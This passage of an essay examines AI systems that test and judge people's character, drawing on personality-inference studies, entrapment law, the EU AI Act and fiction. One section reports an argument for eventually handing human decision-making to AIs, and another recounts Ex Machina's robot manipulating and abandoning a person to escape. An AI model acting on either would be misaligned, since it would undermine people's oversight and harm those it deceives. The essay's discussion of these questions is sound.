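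GPT-4o's lean is only about a seventh of a point, which would rarely change a verdict on its own. But it suggests that models are not simply more lenient than people, even though they were lenient towards Dr Bauer. One possible reason is that authors tend to tell a story in their own favour, and the models allowed for this more than human readers did. Another is that authors describe their own conduct in the most detail, which gives readers more to criticise. If the second explanation is right, a candidate who gave the overseer a full and frank account would do worse than one who said little.

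### Reading traits from posts and jokes

An overseer could also skip the stories and look at what Ben has written over the years. In several studies, researchers have tried to infer people's traits from such writing, nearly always checking the results against questionnaires.

StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) describes an experiment by Leberecht and colleagues in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. They collected the 15 latest Facebook updates of 266 people who had filled in questionnaires about the "Dark Triad": narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive). They then used seven statistical programs, none of them a language model, to predict the questionnaire scores from 144 clues, including the writer's age and gender. Random Forest was the most accurate on all three traits.

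The headline overstates this result. The measure of error that Leberecht and colleagues used shows which program did best, but a program can beat six others and still be too inaccurate to use on an individual.

Research on ordinary personality traits gives a better idea of how accurate such predictions are. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found that the traits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts correlated with people's own reports at 0.29 on average. A model this accurate would correctly rank two people on a trait about 59% of the time. More text may improve accuracy. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo and Settanni, 2025) used two years of posts by 1,214 Italians and stressed the value of combining many inferences about each person.

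According to Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a language model to predict the personality questionnaire results of 668 ChatGPT users from more than 62,000 of their chats. Its accuracy ranged from 35% to 61.8%, depending on the data, and longer histories gave better predictions. The model did worst on conscientiousness, one of the traits an overseer would most want to know about because it covers being responsible and principled.

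Althaus and Baumann hoped for measures of malevolence that a clever person could not fake, and people's reactions to jokes might provide one. *Machine-learning models can detect elevated psychopathy and sadism* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people's ratings of how funny and how cruel they found memes and cartoons helped to identify those with high levels of psychopathy, everyday sadism and, to a lesser degree, narcissism. The ratings did not identify Machiavellianism. In the Facebook study, too, predictions of Machiavellianism relied slightly more on age and gender than on what people wrote. This gap is serious because a manipulative candidate who hides their intentions is the kind of person the government fears. Such a candidate could also learn to fake the ratings by calling cruel jokes unfunny.

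A program that predicts questionnaire scores could learn from the honest answers of volunteers in an anonymous study, who have little reason to lie, and then assess candidates who would not answer the questionnaire honestly. But this works only if the scores reflect what people do. *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that compared people's scores for dark traits with about 57,000 comments they had posted on Reddit. People with higher scores said they took part in more uncivil exchanges online, but their comments were no more toxic than other people's.

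That finding needs some caution, because *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, reports more of a link between the traits and toxic language. Rude comments are also only one kind of bad conduct. Even so, a program could predict every questionnaire answer and still be a poor guide to how someone behaves.

### Trustworthy faces

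Faces are even less directly related to conduct than questionnaire answers are. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-made faces and asked which person was more trustworthy or more competent. Earlier researchers had used people's ratings of many faces to identify which features made a face look trustworthy, then altered faces to have more or less of those features. The "expected" answer was therefore the face people would tend to trust.

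GPT-4o chose the expected face as more trustworthy 73% of the time, and 97% of the time when the two faces differed most. Guessing would give 50%. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a fraudulent investment scheme, it picked the less trustworthy-looking face in 69% of trials, and in 91% when the faces differed most. Lehr and colleagues excluded the questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, so these figures don't reflect how often it would refuse.

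Newer models did no better. Lehr and colleagues asked four models whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio, this time with faces that differed in how competent they looked. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person 75% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 89% and GPT-5 97%. The models were given only the faces and told to rely on instinct if unsure, so the effect might be smaller if they also had a candidate's record. Lehr and colleagues did not ask the three newer models about trustworthiness or crime.

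Other studies of faces have found similar results. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's ratings of traits such as trustworthiness tend to follow the average human impression. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026) found that generative AI rated attractive people as more intelligent and trustworthy. The weaker halo effect that Lerman and Dover found in written descriptions may therefore not apply to pictures.

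Agreement with people doesn't show that an AI system can judge character from faces, because people's own judgements from faces have little or no basis in fact. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, make a related objection to an algorithm that rated the trustworthiness of people in historical portraits. Its developers reported that the ratings rose over the centuries and took this as evidence that trust between people had grown. Spanton and Guest argue that flaws in the method undermine this conclusion, and that the algorithm troublingly resembles physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from the face.

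The objection applies to any system that learns from people's impressions. If people tend to distrust a certain kind of jaw, the system will learn to give faces with that jaw low scores. Calling its output a "trustworthiness score" makes a shared prejudice look like a measurement, and more training data would only make the system reproduce the prejudice more exactly. An overseer that interviews candidates by video might pick up such impressions without anyone intending it, so a government would do better to give it a transcript.

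### Verdicts that nobody has checked

All of these studies measure success against what people say about others or themselves. No published study appears to have recorded an AI system's verdicts on the moral character of real people and then checked them against what those people later did. Researchers do compare statistical predictions of reoffending with later arrests, but those predictions are not verdicts on character. The closest to such a check may be Park and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real choices in games played for money, in which the simulations did poorly.

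A first study would be fairly straightforward. A language model could interview 200 volunteers who had agreed to be observed later in some unspecified way, and rank them by honesty. Some months later, the researchers could overpay each volunteer for a small task and record who pointed out the mistake. With 200 people, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 between the ranking and reporting the overpayment. To show that the interviews added anything, the model's ranking would have to predict who reported it better than rankings by the volunteers' friends and a ranking based on age and gender alone.

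Checking verdicts on candidates for the dangerous machine would be much harder. Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 135 failed the overseer's test. The government appoints only people who passed, so it can count how many of those abuse their power. But it can't see what the 135 who failed would have done, and it would have to appoint some of them to find out how many the overseer had wrongly condemned.

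## Whether people may be tested and judged in this way

Even if everything the overseer says about Anna is true, she can still complain that it had no business planting the file.

### Hoping for a pass, hoping for a failure

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, argue that whether it is wrong to test someone depends partly on what the tester wants to happen. A tester who wants the target to pass is usually doing nothing wrong, even if a pass seems unlikely. Such a test can still be wrong if it causes a lot of distress to settle something trivial, or if the tester only wants to watch someone squirm.

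A tester who wants the target to fail may generally run the test only if the target is likely to do something at least as bad later anyway, and the test would prevent that later act or its harmful effects. In May 1842, John Francis pointed a pistol at Queen Victoria in her carriage and got away. She and Prince Albert drove out again the next day to lure him into the open, and the police caught him when he fired. Francis would probably have tried again, and his arrest stopped him. Hill and colleagues think "Albert intended me to do it" would have been a poor excuse.

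If enough is at stake, a test can be justified even when it doesn't meet these conditions. The police chief who leaves money around the station to calm a suspicious public meets neither. He believes his officers are honest, and any thief he catches could join a laxer force in the next town. Hill and colleagues still think preventing widespread unrest would justify the test.

Entrapment is always harder to justify than temptation, because a tester who asks for a wrong act becomes allied with it. This has been compared to the common view that lying is worse than misleading someone, because a liar vouches for the false statement. Suppose a police officer who disapproves of entrapment has orders to ask suspected dealers for drugs, and asks only people who are likely to refuse. This is still harder to justify than tempting them, because the officer is requesting something nobody should request.

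The overseer asked Anna for nothing, so this objection doesn't apply to it. What the overseer wanted her to do is harder to determine, but the government can at least check what it rewards the overseer for. If the overseer is rewarded for each cheater it catches, it benefits whenever someone fails, so it may learn to set temptations that are hard to resist. Rewarding it for accuracy instead would remove that incentive.

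### Testing millions of people

A human investigator who ran 20 tests a day would need about 2,000 working years to test ten million people. An AI overseer might test them all in an afternoon, perhaps by overpaying each person slightly and recording who reports the mistake.

At the error rates used earlier for applicants, 1.35 million of the ten million would fail, including 950,000 who would never have abused power. An overseer that wanted them to fail would therefore be hoping that many people would do wrong who might otherwise never have done anything as bad.

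When tests are easy to run, an overseer can also keep testing the same person, and if it remembers only failures, it could eventually discredit almost anyone. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of a lapse in any one test, and the lapses are independent. If the overseer tests them 20 times a year, they have an 18% chance of failing at least once in the first year and an 87% chance of doing so within ten years.

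Weighing risks and benefits, as Hill and colleagues do, could permit testing four people who want control of a dangerous machine but rule out testing ten million people going about their lives, even if each test were equally mild. The four can reasonably expect some scrutiny, and a good choice between them could prevent a disaster, whereas the ten million have asked for nothing, and testing any one of them is unlikely to prevent much.

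### Suspicion before the test

Canadian courts limit this kind of testing by the police. They use "entrapment" more broadly than Hill and colleagues do, so merely offering somebody an opportunity to commit a crime can count.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mack* (1988). Norman Mack had five drug convictions but said he had given up drugs for yoga. On police orders, an acquaintance spent six months trying to persuade him to obtain cocaine. Mack kept refusing until the acquaintance and his associates became threatening. The court halted the prosecution. It held that the police entrap someone if they offer an opportunity to commit a crime without a reasonable suspicion that the person is already involved in crime, unless they are acting in a genuine inquiry. Even when they have good grounds for offering the opportunity, they entrap the person if they go further and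 induce the crime.

Alexi, a legal research company, quotes Justice Lamer's two reasons for requiring the police to have suspicion before they test someone. First, without suspicion, the police may draw in people who would otherwise have had nothing to do with crime. Second, testing people's virtue at random is not a proper use of police power, an objection that would apply even if everyone passed.

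The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) shows how small the difference between lawful investigation and entrapment can be. In two investigations, police had unverified tips that someone was selling drugs by phone. In the first, an officer called and asked whether the man could help him out, and the man asked what he needed. The court held that this reply, together with the tip, gave the officer reasonable suspicion before he asked for cocaine. In the second, the man confirmed his name and the officer immediately asked for $80 worth of crack. The court held by five votes to four that this was entrapment, because a name and a tip were not enough for reasonable suspicion. The four dissenting judges thought the public would be bewildered that so much depended on a few words.

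The rule also protects people who were ready to commit the crime. By contrast, Gorman (2023) explains in *Online Entrapment* that once a defendant in an American federal court has credible evidence that the government induced the crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. An American jury may therefore have to consider the defendant's character. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that approach because it would let the police excuse improper conduct by pointing to the character of the person they caught.

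Reasonable suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility of crime. It can also apply to a place. In *Mack*, Justice Lamer gave the example of police who receive several complaints of theft at a bus terminal and leave a handbag there to see who takes it. The police are allowed to test everyone who walks past.

An online "place" can contain an enormous number of people. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Ramelson* (2022), police posted advertisements in the escort section of a website. Once a client agreed to a transaction, an officer posing as the escort said she was under age. The police arrested 104 men in 20 days of operation. The court held that this was not entrapment, because the police reasonably suspected that clients were buying sex from minors through that type of advertisement. But it warned that an online investigation can reach far more people than one in a city street,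 and that an entire website will rarely be a precise enough target.

These rules bind police who are investigating crimes, and using leaked answers is not usually a crime. The reasons behind the rules are still relevant to the overseer, which had no grounds to suspect any of the four candidates. If people had passed around stolen answers in earlier years, it would have had a reason to test everyone who sat the examination, much as the police had at the bus terminal.

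Random drug testing of airline pilots, which few people mind, differs from the overseer's test because it detects something the pilot has already done. The overseer's file gave Anna an opportunity to do something wrong that she might otherwise never have done. Pilots also know about the tests when they take the job. The Canadian reasons are therefore strong objections to testing the general public, but weaker objections to testing volunteers for a dangerous post who know that tests are part of the selection.

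### Suspicion from an algorithm

An overseer might try to satisfy the Canadian rule by predicting who is dishonest and testing only those people. Zaia (2020), in *Forecasting Crime?*, concludes that an algorithm's prediction should not supply reasonable suspicion without further inquiry by the police. Such predictions rely heavily on people's past records, so they could bring back the question of who is disposed to crime, which Canadian courts had excluded from the test for entrapment.

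The records may also be misleading. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 residents, and 13.5% of the people in each would fail a test. If the overseer tests 800 people in the first town and 200 in the second, it will record 108 failures in the first and 27 in the second. An algorithm that counted failures per resident would rate the first town four times as dishonest as the second and send even more tests there. Zaia describes the same cycle in policing, where officers' findings go back into the algorithm that sent the officers out.

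A good algorithm could also protect people by steering investigators away from those they have no reason to suspect. Zaia argues that police with more accurate tools should have to be more selective about whom they test, instead of testing everyone in a wide area. But current models are only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two people ranks higher on a trait. A prediction that weak, with no specific fact to support it, looks more like a hunch than reasonable suspicion.

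Accused people would also struggle to challenge the prediction. In Canada they must prove entrapment themselves, but the company that owns the algorithm may refuse to reveal how it works, and the police may say that revealing it would help criminals. Zaia suggests that an independent body check such tools and their data.

### Testers who are not the state

The law might treat the same test differently if a private company owned the overseer. In American law, a defendant can plead entrapment only if the tempter was working for the government. Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, imagines two people with no history of theft who each accept an offer of security codes and steal from a building. Both believe they are dealing with an ordinary criminal, but one of the tempters is a government agent who plans to have the thief prosecuted. The two thieves made the same choice, so it seems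 odd to excuse only one of them.

Yaffe argues that the two thieves differ in how much they deserve legal punishment, and that the government's misconduct alone does not explain the difference between their cases. Even so, Anna could not use the defence. Yaffe distinguishes giving in to a tempter who proposes a crime from taking bait, such as walking through a door the police have left unlocked.

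Hill and colleagues' moral conditions also apply to private testers, including journalists and vigilantes. A company cannot imprison anyone, and an employee who dislikes its tests can leave. But if one company supplied overseers to thousands of employers, it could shut Anna out of most jobs in her profession, and leaving one employer would not help her much. The case for limits on private testing therefore gets stronger as the testing becomes concentrated in fewer companies.

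### The luck of being tested

Suppose a fifth candidate, Emil, would have used the model answers as readily as Anna, but caught flu and withdrew the day before. Anna now has a record of cheating, and Emil avoided one only because he was ill.

In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel uses the term "circumstantial luck" for luck in the situations a person faces. He compares a German who became a concentration camp officer with someone who would have become one but had moved to Argentina for business reasons in 1930, and lived there quietly and harmlessly. We condemn the officer and not the emigrant, but most of us also believe that people should not be judged for things outside their control, and neither man controlled the historical circumstances he ended up in. Nagel thinks this conflict is deep and does not claim to resolve it.

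In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman tries to remove luck from judgments of blame. He argues that if Emil would freely have cheated, he is as blameworthy as Anna. On this view, Emil is to blame because of what he would have done, even though there is no act to blame him for.

This seems fair to Anna but harsh on everyone else. If the participants in one version of Milgram's experiment were typical, about two-thirds of people who never took part are as blameworthy as those who pressed the last switch. If we also count what people would have done under dictatorships, in famines or with a fortune within reach, hardly anyone escapes blame. People would also deserve credit for the good they would have done, such as chasing a thief along a beach for a stranger. Judging someone would then mean weighing countless imaginary acts, with no agreed way to do it.

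A defender of ordinary practice can say that only Anna made a choice. Until Emil faces the file, he can still decide to leave it alone, and there may be no fact about what he would freely have done. Blaming him in advance would deny him the chance to do better than anyone expected. Someone who sides with Zimmerman can answer that this chance is a matter of luck, and that Anna would gladly have had the flu and been spared the choice.

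A designed test gives all four candidates the same temptation on the same evening, which is fairer than waiting to see what temptations each of them happens to meet. But it can't equalise everything, since one of them may have been up for two nights with a sick parent. It also creates a new difference between people who took the test and people who did not.

How much this matters depends on what the government does with the result. If it only declines to appoint Anna, it can say that it is avoiding a risk rather than punishing her, and that it would also decline to appoint Emil if it knew about him. If it publicly names her as a cheat, she suffers for giving in to a temptation that the overseer chose to put in front of her and that most equally dishonest people never faced.

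### Consent and the right to answer back

When the candidates applied, the overseer could have told them that it might test their honesty without warning. They would then have agreed in general to being deceived, without knowing which situation would be false.

Hill and colleagues think people can give up their right not to be entrapped. They think a police force could make this a condition of employment because corruption is a constant danger in policing, but that entrapment should still be a last resort. The same reasoning supports asking candidates for the dangerous machine to accept milder tests.

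A warning makes the test less informative, because candidates like Ben will be on their guard. A government could reduce this effect by spreading the tests over a year or two, since few people can stay suspicious that long. It cannot get the general public's consent by warning them, because citizens have no application to withdraw, and continuing to live in a country is not agreement to be deceived by its government.

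Agreeing to a test also doesn't mean agreeing to a verdict that can't be challenged. Anna needs to know what the overseer recorded and what standard it used, and she needs a chance to explain herself to someone who can overturn the result. In the British case over English language tests, more than a quarter of the people who appealed won.

As Zaia notes, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but someone who has consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. This does little to protect people if the reviewing official always agrees with the overseer.

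A verdict about what someone did is easier to contest than one about their character. If the overseer says that Anna opened the file at 9.14 p.m., she can show that she was on a train. If it says that she is a dishonest person, it is unclear what evidence could refute this. Even twenty years of honest work might not be enough, because the overseer could reply that she had never been seriously tempted before.

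### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these practices. The bans in its Article 5 have applied since February 2025 and cover both governments and companies.

One is on social scoring, meaning the use of AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by their known, inferred or predicted personality. The Act forbids such scoring only when it leads to bad treatment that is in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. An overseer that rejected David because of how he had treated his neighbours over the years could well break this rule, but one that used conduct in an examination to decide who had passed it probably would not.

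Another ban covers AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. An overseer could not lawfully predict from Ben's personality alone that he would use the machine to commit crimes. If the overseer also relied on what Ben did in a test, a court might have to decide whether his behavior there was a further fact or only another measure of his personality.

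The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might exempt an overseer that guards a dangerous machine. It also classes AI that selects people for jobs as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

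### Judging requests instead of people

An AI system can often judge a request instead of the character of the person making it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude recommends this when Claude can't verify who it is talking to. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context and asking which way of responding would be best overall.

Claude should tell people which cleaning products are dangerous to mix even if one in 1,000 of those who ask means harm, because nearly all of them want to avoid an accident and the warning is printed on the bottles. If they ask how to make a virus more contagious, Claude should refuse all 1,000, because one success could kill millions.

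The reasoning can be written as a simple rule. If *p* is the share of people who would misuse the answer, *h* is the harm each of them would do, and *b* is the benefit to each of the others, then answering is better when

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

If one person in 1,000 would misuse the answer, refusing is better only when the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. If 60% would misuse it, answering is still better when the benefit is more than 1.5 times the harm. The constitution similarly allows Claude to help with some tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, and to refuse others even if only one in a million does.

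When Claude refuses in this way, it isn't accusing anyone. A virologist may find the refusal frustrating, but Claude has not called her a terrorist, and she doesn't have to prove that she is a good person. The constitution also lets Claude consider intentions that people reveal. Claude should explain how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not to someone who says they want to steal their grandmother's money. Even then, Claude is responding to a stated plan and doesn't have to judge the person's character.

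OpenAI's models should also serve what people value, within firm limits that the company sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). A model can follow an instruction, or refuse it as harmful, without deciding whether the person who gave it is good.

A government could treat the dangerous machine in the same way. It could require two other people to approve each serious command and have the overseer check commands for danger, instead of searching for someone it can trust with every command. Ben might do well in that post because somebody would always be watching him.

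This approach has limits. A patient wrongdoer can divide a harmful plan into harmless-looking requests, and a system that judges each one separately will approve them all. Some posts also include the power to change the rules, and a controller who can replace the people who approve commands can escape the checks. The government would still need to know something about the candidates, but it would need to know less if the controller could do fewer irreversible things alone.

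### Who has the last word

The dispute over the overseer's authority is part of a wider one about whether people should hand important decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people eventually should. He says that AI systems could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. He favours systems that reflect on moral arguments and revise their values, because locking in today's values would also lock in today's mistakes.

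Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future that nobody guided by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If these guesses are roughly right, keeping people in charge could lose most of the value the future could have had. But they are only guesses, and they depend on disputed views about how good a future with vast numbers of happy digital minds would be.

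Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handover only later, once there is strong evidence that AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims, and that they are good at philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent and intelligent enough. They should also have a record of good decisions where less is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog says Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

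An obvious objection is that a handover would take away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to elected representatives, that people could keep control of nearby resources, and that on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. The comparison with representatives is weak in one respect, because voters can remove representatives but people might not be able to reverse a handover.

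The argument became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

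Amodei's distinction is useful here, although the overseer's work includes both kinds of activity. Checking who opened a file is a task, but deciding who will control a machine that could do great harm to everyone is much closer to governing, especially if nobody can reverse the decision.

Both sides could accept an overseer that advises the government for now, since Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. They would disagree about what should happen once the overseer had proved more reliable than the officials it advised. Officials who could still overrule it would sometimes appoint a person it had rightly rejected, but if they lost that power, a candidate it had wrongly rejected would have nobody to appeal to.

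## What fiction shows about machines that test people

Writers have often imagined AI overseers that nobody can overrule. These stories can serve as thought experiments about testing character. The author decides who sets the test, what counts as passing and what happens afterwards, and the reader can then ask whether the verdict was justified.

### A trolley with real people on the tracks

In *The Human Touch*, a short story by Brian Clegg in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, alien AIs abduct the narrator from Westminster Bridge and bring them aboard a starship. They want someone to represent humanity, and have looked for a person who knows a lot but isn't too intelligent. Depending on one decision, they will either admit Earth to a trading partnership or destroy humanity as too dangerous to join.

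The decision is a version of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. If the narrator presses a button, the trolley will switch to another track and kill one person instead. The aliens insist that all six people are real, because people who know a dilemma is hypothetical take that into account when they answer. The narrator waits until the front wheels have passed the switch, then presses the button. The rear wheels take the other track, the trolley derails without killing anyone, and the aliens applaud.

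The aliens never say what standard they used. Some philosophers would divert the trolley because one death is better than five, and others would refuse to kill a person who was in no danger. If only derailing the trolley counts as a pass, the aliens would have destroyed humanity for giving either answer. Their only hint is to think about what is possible, which suggests they were looking for ingenuity. But ingenuity is weak evidence of whether a species is dangerous. A ruthless general might see how to derail a trolley sooner than a kind person who knew nothing about railways.

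The narrator also gambled. Suppose a badly timed press was equally likely to come too early, killing one person, or too late, killing five. A failed attempt would then kill three people on average. Diverting the trolley in time kills one, so trying to derail it saves more lives on average only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. The narrator had about a minute to think and no experience with trolleys, so a cautious examiner might have called the attempt reckless. The verdict might have been the opposite if the attempt had failed, even though the narrator would have been the same person with the same motives.

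The verdict on humanity depends on luck in another way, because the aliens tested only one person. If one person in five would think of derailing the trolley, and nothing else counts as a pass, humanity had an 80% chance of being destroyed. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the aliens could have estimated that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. They still would not have known how dangerous humanity is, since that depends less on typical people than on the few who control its weapons. They probably learned more about the danger from the human news and other media they had studied thoroughly before they arrived than from the trolley test.

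The aliens put six people in the path of a trolley to find out whether humans are dangerous. They could argue that protecting many worlds from a violent species justifies the risk, but they didn't need real victims, because the narrator's choice depends on whether the people seem real and the aliens can create perfect illusions. The narrator says that they don't believe the people are real and never goes down to check, so the aliens may have risked six lives to learn what someone does when they think the victims aren't real.

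Since the aliens' test, the narrator has been unable to make decisions, and tells the whole story to explain why they can't choose between red and white wine. This is a joke, but it describes a real way that testing can harm people. The aliens rewarded the narrator for distrusting the options and looking for another, and someone who does that with every choice will be unable to make even small decisions. Practical wisdom includes knowing which decisions deserve so much thought. If the aliens repeated the test a week later, the person who saved humanity might be unable to choose before the trolley hit the five people.

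### Games that are not games

A child rejects a similar choice in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985). Ender Wiggin is training at a military school in space for a war against an alien species. The pupils play a computer game that adapts to each child, and officers study how they play. In the game, a giant offers Ender's character two drinks, and the character dies whichever one he chooses. After many attempts, Ender kills the giant by digging into its eye, and his character can then enter a new land.

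Ender and Clegg's narrator both find an answer that nobody offered them. The narrator's answer saves everyone, while Ender's is a killing that horrifies him even though it happened in a game. An examiner who rewarded any escape from a dilemma would pass them both. The officers want a commander who will win, so they may favor Ender for the same trait that horrifies him.

Ender believes his final examination is another simulation. He wins it by destroying the enemy's home planet, partly in the hope that such a brutal move will get him thrown out of the school, and then learns that the ships and the planet were real. The officers hid this because they thought that anyone with enough empathy to understand the enemy would never knowingly wipe it out. Clegg's aliens want the narrator to believe that the victims are real so that the choice will reveal something about the narrator, whereas the officers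 deceive Ender so that his character will not get in the way. His attack shows how he plays games, and it would be a mistake to infer from it that he is a willing mass killer.

### Candidates who forget who they are

The testers in *Project M, Round 17*, a short story from the Effective Altruism Forum, are also human. After a dark period of history, researchers run an experiment much like Milgram's, and people choose their leaders from the few participants who refused to hurt a stranger. Those leaders have to test their successors in ways that nobody will recognise, so they disguise the tests more and more elaborately.

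Eventually, candidates volunteer to spend a year in a simulated world. The testers suppress the candidates' memories and give them memories of a life there. In that world, which is plainly ours, millions of people die for lack of things that others have in abundance, hardly anyone works on dangers that could end humanity, and animals suffer so that people can have trivial goods. Everyone in the first group fails because nobody does anything substantial about these problems. For the next group, the testers add a few people who are already working on the problems, and give each candidate the memory of having just read a story that explains the test, which is the same story the reader has just read.

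Candidates who have forgotten that they are candidates can't perform for the testers, but they may not be the same people who will later rule. The philosopher John Locke thought that people remain the same person as far as they are conscious of their own past. On his view, a candidate who remembers nothing of her earlier life is a different person during the year of the test, so it would be unfair to reject the original candidate for what that person did.

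If character is a set of lasting dispositions, more of it might survive, since someone who loses their memory can still be patient or quick-tempered. But some dispositions depend on memories. A candidate may be generous to strangers because a stranger once rescued her, or distrust authority because she once obeyed an order and regretted it. By replacing these memories, the testers learn what she would have been like if she had grown up in our world, but she will rule in her own world with her memories restored.

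The candidate agreed to all this beforehand, but once inside she doesn't know that she agreed, so she can't ask to leave.

A test that everyone fails also can't help anyone choose between candidates. Everyone may have failed the first test more because of the situation than because of their character. Latané and Rodin found that one passive stranger was enough to stop most participants from helping, and these candidates spent a year surrounded by passive strangers. The testers respond by making the test easier until someone might pass. A candidate who then passes will have joined an effort others had begun, which takes less independence than starting one, and perhaps less than ruling requires.

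### Ava's questions

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, a programmer, Caleb, spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, to find out whether Nathan's robot, Ava, is conscious. In their fifth session, according to the transcript *Ex Machina (2014)* on Scraps from the Loft, Ava tests him instead. She warns him that she will know if he lies. When he says his favourite colour is red, she tells him that is a lie, and he admits he doesn't really have one. Then she asks whether he is a good person. Caleb tries to stop the test, but she insists. He says he thinks so, and she doesn't call this answer a lie.

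Confluence's *Are you a good person?*, an essay on the film, takes this to mean that Ava knows he is telling the truth. But she can know only that he believes what he says. A fanatic sure of his own goodness would also pass. A conscientious woman painfully aware of her faults might hesitate and seem to be lying. A perfect lie detector would show an overseer what candidates think of themselves, which questionnaires already measure when people answer honestly.

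Ava then asks what will happen to her if she fails Caleb's test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. Nobody tests him, and he has no answer when she asks why she is treated differently. Science News' *‘Ex Machina’ explores humanity as much as AI* describes the film as a study of power, including the power of testers over the people they test. Anna could ask the overseer the same questions.

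Caleb eventually learns that Nathan has been assessing him too. Nathan chose him because his internet searches showed a good man with no family or girlfriend, and he wanted to know whether Ava could manipulate such a man into helping her escape. She succeeds. Caleb takes a serious risk to free her, and she leaves him locked in the building. Nathan and Ava both judged his character correctly and used what they knew against him.

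A real Nathan would have less reason to be confident, given how poorly models infer personality from what people write online. Even in the film, Nathan's knowledge of Caleb has limits. During a power cut, when the usual cameras are off, he secretly films Caleb planning the escape and thinks he has found out in time to stop it. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan might be watching and had reprogrammed the doors the day before.

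Roess (2016), in *Old Answers to New Questions*, points out that an AI can pass Nathan's test only by deceiving and manipulating somebody, so any AI that passes will be amoral. The design of a test can skew the results for people in the same way, as when an overseer's planted files favour candidates who can spot them.

Roess also finds the ending implausible. In computer simulations where players meet repeatedly, those who cooperate and forgive tend to do better than those who exploit everyone, so a truly intelligent Ava would not abandon her only ally. But that result depends on repeated meetings, and Ava had no plans to see Caleb again. He was also probably the only living person who knew what she was.

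### A score for everyone

In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012–2013), a computer network called the Sibyl System constantly scans everybody in twenty-second-century Japan and scores how likely they are to commit a crime, so the government doesn't need to set tests. Police officers carry guns that read the score. According to the *Psycho-Pass* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the guns stun people whose scores are above a threshold and kill those whose scores are high enough to suggest an immediate threat.

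Early in the series, a kidnapping victim is so traumatised that their score reaches the level that permits killing. Akane Tsunemori, a new inspector, stuns the colleague who is about to shoot, then calms the victim until the score falls. Nobody's character improves that much in a few minutes, so the scanner must have been responding to distress. Later, Shogo Makishima murders Akane's friend in front of her. Akane's gun will not fire at him because he is "criminally asymptomatic", meaning his score stays low whatever he does.

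Both errors may occur because the scanner confuses a troubled mind with a dangerous one. Repeating the scan would not help, because Makishima would get the same wrong score every time.

Such errors would also be hard to notice. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, observes that people whom Sibyl has classed as latent criminals often go on to commit crimes because they feel they have nothing left to lose. Anyone who compared scores with later crimes would therefore overestimate the scores' accuracy. *Mindless happiness*, another study of the series, argues that its citizens have given up thinking critically about their society in exchange for a stable and happy life, so few of them would make the comparison.

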